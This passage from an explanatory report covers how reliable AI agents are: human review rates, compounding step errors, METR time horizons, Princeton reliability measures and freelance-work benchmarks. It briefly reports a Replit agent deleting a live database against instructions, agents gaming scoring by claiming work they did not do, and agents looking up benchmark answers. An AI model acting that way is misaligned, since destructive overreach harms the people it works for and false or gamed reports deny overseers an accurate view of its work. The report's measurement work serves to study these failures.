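where *d* is the share of missed defects that lead to a revert. If reviewers were catching less, the share could have stayed flat because the new code contained fewer errors, or because people noticed fewer defects or repaired them in some other way. It is also possible that automated reviewers caught what people no longer did, or that the missing human comments had never caught much. He and colleagues also checked whether AI-written changes led to more bug fixes by the same author within two weeks, and found no sign of it. They call that link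 coarse, however, and warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and how hard the code will be to maintain.

Scrutiny has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes per quarter. People typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines have fallen by about half since early 2024, including on changes with no trace of AI.

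Automated review could relieve the pressure if it found errors that people miss. Two independent checks that each catch 60% of errors would cut a 5% error rate to 0.8%. But if the automated reviewer catches only what the person would have caught anyway, 2% still gets through, and a model that checks a similar model's work may share its weak areas. In a controlled study described in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), expert developers who saw AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, developers who used AI for review still had difficulty with the volume. The interviews suggest that overloaded teams are the ones that turn to AI review, so the survey can't show whether they would have been worse off without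 it.

### When the system outperforms its reviewers

Some researchers doubt that review is worth having once a system is better than the people checking it. The formula with *s* shows why they might be right. If the system is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers correct 60% of its errors, review improves accuracy only if they wrongly change fewer than about 0.6% of its right answers, and few people are that careful.

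Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

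An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) stresses that the results depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the team outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, and where the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54.

In the medical trials, AI alone usually did better than the clinicians who used it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. In the dermatology study, the counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, about five points more often than the physicians who used it. The physicians corrected 31 of its wrong answers but got 67 questions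 wrong that it had answered correctly. Everett and colleagues designed their system for collaboration, and the clinicians who used it came closer to matching its score. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), and its lead over those clinicians was not statistically significant.

These averages are a weaker argument against review than they seem. The experiments in *AutoAnalysis* vary widely, and less than a tenth of the comparisons included the AI alone. Comparing the team with the better of the person and the AI working alone also slightly favours the solo performer, because the better result is partly due to luck. Most importantly, a system might make fewer mistakes overall than the import firm's staff and still need an accountant for the tax forms. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks.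 They treat this as a hypothesis, because the studies with a division of labour may have differed in other ways.

Breast screening is a practical example of people and AI in separate roles. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, an AI system replaced the second of two human readers, and people settled disagreements. The results were no worse than with two human readers, within the study's margin. The study compared this arrangement with human readers, not with AI alone, so it doesn't show whether the human reader improved on the AI's results.

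Review can be worthwhile even when it increases the number of errors, if the errors it removes cost much more than the ones it adds. Suppose a system is wrong 1% of the time, and reviewers catch half its errors but spoil 2% of its right answers. The overall error rate rises from 1% to about 2.5%. If each of the system's errors costs £5,000 and each error the reviewers introduce costs £50, the expected cost per case still falls from £50 to about £26, before paying the reviewers. If both kinds of error cost the same, the firm would do better to accept the system's answers unreviewed.

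## What changes when no one checks each step

When a person reviews every output, they can catch an error before later work depends on it. An autonomous agent builds on its own earlier steps without that review, so one early mistake can spoil a whole job.

Suppose the import firm lets an agent clear shipments through customs by itself. The job has 20 steps, from reading the invoice to paying the duty, and a shipment clears only if all 20 go right. If step *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ* and errors are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability

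*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₂₀

The agent gets each of 19 steps right 99.5% of the time, but at the other step, choosing the tariff code, it is right only 80% of the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.995¹⁹ × 0.8, or 73%. If a customs clerk who is right 99.5% of the time chooses the code instead, that chance rises to 0.995²⁰, or 90%.

A second agent has the same average success per step, about 98.5%, but no weak step. The clerk can help it much less.

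| | Agent alone | Clerk does one step |
|---|---|---|
| One weak step, and the clerk does that step | 73% | 90% |
| One weak step, and the clerk picks a step at random | 73% | 74% |
| All steps at 98.5% | 74% | 75% |

Without human help, the two agents are about equally unreliable. The uneven one is much easier to fix, but only if the firm knows which step is weak. A clerk who takes over a random step has a one-in-twenty chance of picking the tariff code, so the expected gain in reliability is less than one percentage point. To be sure of covering the weak step without knowing which it is, the clerk would have to do or check all 20 steps, and the agent would no longer be autonomous.

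A person can cover a known weakness by reviewing the agent's work instead of doing the step by hand. If the clerk reviews the agent's tariff codes and corrects 60% of the wrong ones, success rises to 84%.

Longer jobs require a higher success rate at each step. If all the steps are equally hard, a 20-step job needs 99.5% success per step to succeed 90% of the time, and a 200-step job needs 99.95%.

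### Dependent errors and recovery

These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. In practice, errors often cluster because some shipments are harder than others. Clustering raises the success rate, since several errors on one shipment spoil only that shipment. In the extreme case, all of the uneven agent's other errors fall on shipments that already have the wrong tariff code, and it succeeds 80% of the time. The even agent could reach 98.5% in the same way. Clustering can help a lot when no step is weak, but it can't raise the overall success rate above that of the weakest required step.

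Recovering from errors also raises the success rate. If the uneven agent notices and repairs half its errors at every step, its success rate rises from 73% to 86%. If it repairs half its errors on ordinary steps but none of its wrong tariff codes, the rate rises only to 76%. The lower figure is the safer guess, because an agent that doesn't know the right code may not recognise a wrong one.

An error can also make further errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that language models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the text they were working from. Making the models larger didn't solve this, although letting them reason before answering helped. This effect can lower the success rate only when the agent might otherwise have recovered from the first error, but in any case it can add to the damage before anyone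 notices. Sinha and colleagues also point out that small gains per step add up. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% a step roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete at any given success rate.

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the multiplication rule directly. They work at Postman, which makes tools for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. They gave 19 models small repair jobs, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading, singly and in chains of up to 20. The models succeeded on 93% of the single jobs. They succeeded on 74% of the 20-job chains when chains that no model passed are excluded, and 61% when they are included. Success on the 20-job chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the single-job success rates.

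The test's design probably explains part of that gap. Few of the jobs in a chain depend on one another, and a typical successful run of a 20-job chain made only 14 calls, so the agents could skip some of the work. Multiplying all 20 success rates counts steps that the final result didn't need. The finding is a good reason not to apply the formula to every item in a plan, but weak evidence that agents recover well.

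Most of the failures also came from one weakness. In 77% of failed runs, the agent did the work correctly and went wrong only in delivering the answer, for example by leaving out a reference number. If that share holds for the 20-job chains, fixing the delivery step alone would raise their success rate from 74% to about 94%.

### A half-life for agents

Most real jobs don't come divided into steps with known success rates. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gets round this by measuring a job by the time a person would need for it. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumes that the agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of that time. Survival analysts call this chance the *hazard rate*. When it is constant, success falls exponentially with the length of the task:

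*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*₅₀)

*T*₅₀ is the agent's half-life, the length of task that it completes half the time. The evaluation group METR reports this as the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of 8 hours will complete a 16-hour task 25% of the time. So an agent that can do Monday's work can't necessarily do Monday's and Tuesday's, because it has to get both days right.

The length of task that an agent completes with probability *p* is

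*Tₚ* = *T*₅₀ × ln *p* / ln 0.5

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of the half-life. The first data roughly agreed. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25 compared with the predicted 0.32. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so agents do worse on short tasks than a constant hazard implies.

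In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis that fits METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more setting:

*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ]

Here *s* sets the time scale. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if *k* is above 1, it rises. The fitted values were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The difference is small in the middle of the curve and very large for short tasks that need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours, the two models give:

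| Success required | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, Weibull with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 90% | 73 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |

On long tasks, the Weibull curve predicts the higher success rate of the two, 35% instead of 25% for a 16-hour task. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain. A firm that needs 99% success should therefore run the agent on its own short jobs and count the failures, rather than estimate the 99% horizon from a published 50% horizon.

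Even the claim that the hazard falls during a task is doubtful, because the data come from different tasks. Suppose the hazard is constant in every task, but the agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of them and 1 hour on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is then about 2.6 hours. At twice that length it succeeds 36% of the time, rather than the 25% that a single constant hazard would give, because nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier kind of task. The overall success curve therefore looks as if the hazard falls over time, even though it is constant in every task.

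Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Zhao proposes distinguishing these cases by running each task more than once. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed at both of two runs of a 4-hour task as at one run of an 8-hour task with the same hourly hazard, because both involve 8 hours of exposure. If the hazard rises during a task, the agent is less likely to succeed at the 8-hour run than at both 4-hour runs.

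Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, the five strongest models showed evidence of a rising one. The newer release was less clear, and the effect disappeared among the strongest models when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. If long tasks are harder in ways that human working time doesn't capture, the hazard would seem to rise even if it didn't.

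If a firm can check a job only once, an early check would find more failures if the hazard falls during the job, because most failures then happen early, and a late check would find more if the hazard rises. The firm can't tell from the published curves which applies, but it can record where its own agent's failed runs went wrong. Those records would also show the spike in risk at the tariff code, wherever it comes in the job, which a smooth curve leaves out.

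### Twelve measures of reliability

The product formula and the half-life model predict whether a run will succeed. A firm that leaves an agent unsupervised also needs to know whether the agent will keep succeeding when it repeats a task. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time. The steady agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. If each task is run five times, the steady agent succeeds every time on 90% of tasks, and the erratic agent on about 59% (0.9⁵). Testing each task once is enough to find the ones the steady agent fails, but the erratic agent can fail on any task, even one it passed in testing.

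Both agents get the same score on an ordinary benchmark. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers twelve measures that separate them and capture other differences. The Princeton researchers took four dimensions of reliability from how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars.

| Dimension | What it asks | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Average over tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed |
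| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is its stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

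The steady agent has a consistency of 1, because *p̂* is always 1 or 0. The erratic agent has a consistency of (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so consistency means little without accuracy. Running each task only a few times inflates the score. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average, because it would often succeed all five times by luck, and even a coin toss would average 0.2.

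Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes similar actions from run to run, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much its costs vary. Their consistency score weights outcomes, actions and costs equally. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that people usually answer correctly but that take several steps, such as searching the web, reading a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. They used 165 of these tasks. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent deals with a simulated airline customer, follows the airline's policies and changes bookings in a database. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right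 state. An earlier check had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times, with further runs under changed conditions.

### What the agents did

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, shows outcome consistency ranging from 0.55 to 0.87, or roughly 0.44 to 0.84 after removing the inflation from having only five runs. The agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

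To test robustness, the researchers made tools fail, changed data formats and reworded the instructions. Most agents scored close to 1 on tool failures, but the test was mild. It triggered a fault on 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, the test software retried each call up to three times, so only about 2% of calls would have reached the agent as failures. Rewording reduced accuracy more. The researchers rewrote requests as a hurried user might type them, with abbreviations and small errors but the same meaning. Scores for this on the dashboard range from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its normal accuracy. Several models lost more accuracy on GAIA than on τ-bench, perhaps because the airline agent in τ-bench has few valid actions to choose from, while a misread GAIA question can lead to a completely different web search.

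To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after each task how confident it was that it had succeeded. Newer models were better *calibrated*, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent's average confidence can match its success rate even if it is just as confident on the tasks it fails as on those it completes. The researchers measured how well confidence separated the two using AUROC, the ranking score that Zhou and colleagues used for ADeLe's forecasts. Guessing gives 0.5, and the agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent on the dashboard succeeded 80% of the time and scored 0.54. A firm could not rely on such an agent to hand its doubtful cases to a person, because its confidence barely distinguishes its failures from its successes.

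A language model checked safety by reading the records of each run and looking for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or changing a booking without the customer's consent. Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The combined safety score can still be more reassuring than it should be. One agent scored 0.98 despite breaking a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity slightly above "medium". At that rate, an agent handling 1,000 customers a day would break a rule for 40 of them.

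The severity of failures matters more when no one checks each step, because some failures can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how severe their failures are, for example if one puts files in the wrong folder and the other deletes them.

### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

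Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the two scales aren't comparable. An agent that fails nearly every task can still earn a high consistency score, and an agent that always states 50% confidence gets 0.75 for predictability, even though its confidence doesn't help predict which tasks it will fail. It is fairer to compare how far each score falls short of perfect, and by that measure reliability still lags, but by much less than the raw scores suggest. From the lowest-ranked agent to the highest, the shortfall in accuracy shrinks by about 70%, from 83 to 25 percentage points, and the shortfall in reliability shrinks by almost 60%, from 0.31 to 0.13.

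The evidence on individual dimensions is stronger than the overall trend, though it also has limits. With 26 τ-bench tasks, each task is worth almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one set of surrounding software, and a different set might change the results. They have also had to make corrections. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on an earlier draft, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Those figures are too low because the formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed. The team also found that GAIA agents could look up the answers, in some cases by opening a copy of the benchmark online, and has since blocked the routes it found.

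In late November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard were still GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Other researchers have tested the consistency of some newer models.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Its results were fairly consistent across runs, since an agent with a 66.5% chance on every task would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded on 51.7% of single runs. It completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so its result varied between runs on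 more than three-quarters of the tasks. Even 20 successes in 20 runs show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on that task is below 14%.

The most accurate model isn't always the most consistent. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks on 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once in five runs on more tasks (47 against 36), but GPT-6 Astra earned them on all five runs on more tasks (15 against 9). A firm that can try several times and check the results should prefer Opus 5.5 for this work, while one that will use the first answer unchecked has a reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra, though its lower average counts against it. A stable benchmark score is also no evidence that an agent will perform consistently on a given task. Claude Fable 5.1 varied most from run to run on individual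 tasks, yet its overall score was the most stable because the variations cancelled out.

Weaker models can look deceptively good when they get several attempts. Among the 19 models that Wan and colleagues tested, the share of tasks solved at least once in five runs varied by only seven percentage points, while the share solved all five times varied by 44. Repeating the tasks also changes how to interpret a single score. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Sonnet solved 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 every time.

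### Whether more capability would be enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that firms should require more reliability from agents that have more autonomy. An odd suggestion from a coding assistant is only a nuisance when a programmer reads each one, but the errors of an agent that issues refunds by itself reach customers. They think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system.

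The catch rate gives a rough idea of how much the requirement should rise. If reviewers catch and correct 60% of errors without changing any right answers to wrong ones, a 90% accurate agent produces 96% correct work. An agent without reviewers needs to be 96% accurate to match that. If reviewers catch only 30%, it needs to be 93% accurate. Careless review therefore weakens the argument for keeping an agent in a limited role, though it doesn't make the unattended agent safer.

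An average across dimensions is a poor basis for such a requirement, because good robustness can raise an unpredictable system's score without making the system more predictable in use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts the Princeton measures, keeps them separate, and recommends setting a minimum for each before the tests begin.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measures because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that an agent that never failed would be reliable, since it would be consistent and could be certain of every answer, but they call this irrelevant to current agents and expect harder benchmarks to keep accuracy well short of 100%. In their essay, they estimate that unpredictable errors would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they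 doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that. They concede that reliability would reach 100% within three years if its trend continued in a straight line, but they expect each further tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the last.

The objection is stronger for consistency than their reply suggests. If an agent's average accuracy is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so agents must eventually become more consistent as they become more accurate. No such rule applies to severity or to an agent's ability to recognise its own failures. If the import firm's agent clears 10,000 shipments a year with 99% accuracy, it still gets 100 wrong. If those 100 follow no pattern, and the agent is just as confident about them as about the rest, someone would have to check all 10,000 shipments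 to find them.

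## What agentic evaluations show about autonomous use

In an *agentic evaluation*, a system must complete a multi-step task by acting in a software or simulated environment. Testers use these evaluations to see, for example, whether an agent will find an invoice, file the customs declaration and stop when a payment fails. A written test can't show this, even if it shows that the model knows the right tariff code.

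The import firm could build a test environment from a copy of its database, a dummy version of the customs website and a folder of old invoices. The testers give the agent instructions, tools and a limit on time and computing cost. They also need a *scaffold*, the software that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. When a run ends, they check the database and the dummy website as well as the agent's final message, because an agent can report that it has cleared a shipment when no declaration exists.

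### From a thousand runs to one number

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure behind the best-known measurements. In the *elicitation* stage, METR tries a model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set. The thousand or so runs should take about a day, but software breaks and tasks need repairs, so a measurement usually takes at least one or two weeks.

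METR also looks for *reward hacks*, runs in which the agent got the score without doing the work. The import firm's agent might write "cleared" in the database without filing anything, if the scoring program reads only the database. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. If an agent honestly succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, honestly fails in 30 and cheats in 20, its success rate is 50% if the reviewers count cheating as failure, 62.5% if they drop those runs, and 70% if they count cheating as success. In June 2026 METR said it could not produce a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

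To calculate a time horizon, METR also needs to know how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

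*p*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + e^(−*β* log₂(*T*₅₀/*t*))]

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *T*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks it averaged about 0.6, which means that each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would perform like this:

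| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is therefore 3.2 hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Both figures refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A time horizon doesn't show how consistent an agent is from run to run. METR examined this for GPT-5, an August 2025 model whose horizon it estimated at the time to be 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

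If every task had been a coin toss, all six runs would have given the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Success therefore depended mostly on which task the agent got, and much less on chance differences between runs. This limits what a firm can gain by retrying. Six coin tosses would give at least one success 98% of the time, but GPT-5 succeeds at least once in six attempts on only about two-thirds of tasks, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always fails.

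### Running out of hard tasks

The reliability of a time horizon estimate depends on the tasks of about that length. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks. According to METR, 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, but it timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Metavert reports that only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or longer. If an agent succeeds on three of five tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

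The margins of error are correspondingly wide. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it was "at least 16 hours", with a range of 8.5 to 55. When METR added that result in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

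Horizon estimates also change with the method. When METR enlarged its suite of 170 tasks and switched to new testing software, GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to chance, and only a small part to the software. METR (2026) later corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which cut recent models' estimates by up to 20% and affected older models less. A buyer comparing two models should use figures from the same version of the test.

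*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, published on 20 November, and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. Faisal also reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year. The international expert report summarised by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives a less certain forecast, in which progress could slow, continue or accelerate dramatically before 2030. A firm therefore shouldn't grant permissions now based on the capabilities it expects next year.

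Models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, and METR's staff may be demanding judges of work in their own speciality. But a firm can't rely on a time horizon measured mostly on software tasks if its agent also has to decide what is worth doing.

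Time is also an awkward measure for work with no natural end. METR instead proposes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed, so $10,000 would buy about 4%. It let six models spend up to $10,000 per run. The best, Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, and the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so the better agents were good value only for small improvements. However, the estimate of human labour costs is very uncertain, and newer models might do much better.

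### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025, its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* covered a wider range of work. It estimated how long the tasks in nine existing benchmarks would take people and fitted similar curves to published scores, with few new tests. Time horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes. For operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, they were about 50 times shorter.

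Computer use was improving at a similar rate, though, so it was about two years behind. (A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, and the doubling time was then around four months.) Self-driving was improving much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. Length barely predicted difficulty for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 82% right on clips under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A time horizon means little in such a domain, and an ordinary success rate is more useful.

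These are rough estimates. Many of the benchmarks had no human timings, and where METR had only an overall score it had to assume a slope of 0.6. The low figure for computer use may also reflect clumsy tools, since 75% of the failures examined on one of the benchmarks involved inaccurate mouse clicks. The figures are also well over a year old, which is a long time in this field.

Newer results still show large differences between domains. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores on two agentic tests. Fable 5.2 leads on FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, with 69.9%, against 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Gemini leads with 53.9%, against 51.4% for Fable and 41.4% for Astra. One test may be harder than the other, so a model's two scores can't be compared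 directly, but the rankings can. A firm that used the coding scores to choose an agent for office paperwork would have picked Fable, even though Gemini scored higher on business workflows.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems because it uses work that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects from 358 freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human evaluators compare each agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

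| When | Agent | Projects at professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| June 2026 | Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it published the last figure along with scores of about 21% for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The July figure covers only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to Fable 5 before the evaluators had finished, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The model would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the missing projects and 24% if it had passed them all.

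Few people foresaw such a rapid rise. In June 2026, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who worked on the index, said in Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) that she "wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump". The top score almost quadrupled within a month. She advised companies to base decisions on existing proof, not projections, which is sensible, although that proof now goes out of date in weeks.

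Better models account for only part of the rise. In the July round, the evaluators added a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent them back for changes until it approved them or the money ran out. The evaluators also capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable's tokens (the units of text that developers pay for) cost more. A customer who runs the same model once, without a second agent checking the work, should expect a lower success rate.

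Evaluators sometimes preferred AI-made logos to the professionals' versions, which Sehwag attributes partly to how subjective such work is. Agents had more trouble with work that had to meet a specification. Sehwag's example is a window design, which is worthless if the dimensions are wrong, however good it looks. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model still had flaws that an evaluator could discover only by opening the model.

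The index and METR's horizon give very different impressions of GPT-6 Astra. METR's curve, with a horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6, would predict about 75% success on an 11.5-hour project. Half the projects in the index are no longer than that, so the agent should have scored at least 37% even if it failed all the others. It scored about 21%. The freelance projects involve more design and visual work than METR's tasks, and people grade them more strictly than a program would. According to 新智元, a project's length doesn't predict its difficulty for AI in this index, so the horizon was unsuitable for forecasting the score.

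A score of 41% is much too low for an agent that sends its work straight to clients, but it may be high enough for one whose work a person checks. The projects were worth about $600 on average. If an attempt by the agent costs $150, a reliable reviewer costs $60, and the client pays a freelancer $600 whenever the agent fails, trying the agent first costs about $713 per project at a 16% success rate and about $562 at 41%. Going straight to the freelancer costs $600. The agent saves money once its success rate exceeds 35%, so an improvement could justify using it in a limited role even if it still fails most of the time.

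### From the test to the job

Some companies have begun to measure agents on work their own staff give them. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported new measurements of how unevenly such agents perform.

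TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that by October, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Over the same period, their completion rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. A curve like METR's, drawn through the middle of those two ranges, would cross 50% at a little over two hours. The two announcements are compatible, because an agent that can do some three-day tasks may still fail most tasks that take an afternoon.

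TechRadar reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 69% at communication, 58% at analysis, 43% at building research infrastructure and 25% at writing serving software, which runs finished models for users. A manager who knew only the overall average could easily give an agent too little freedom to monitor training runs and too much to write serving software.

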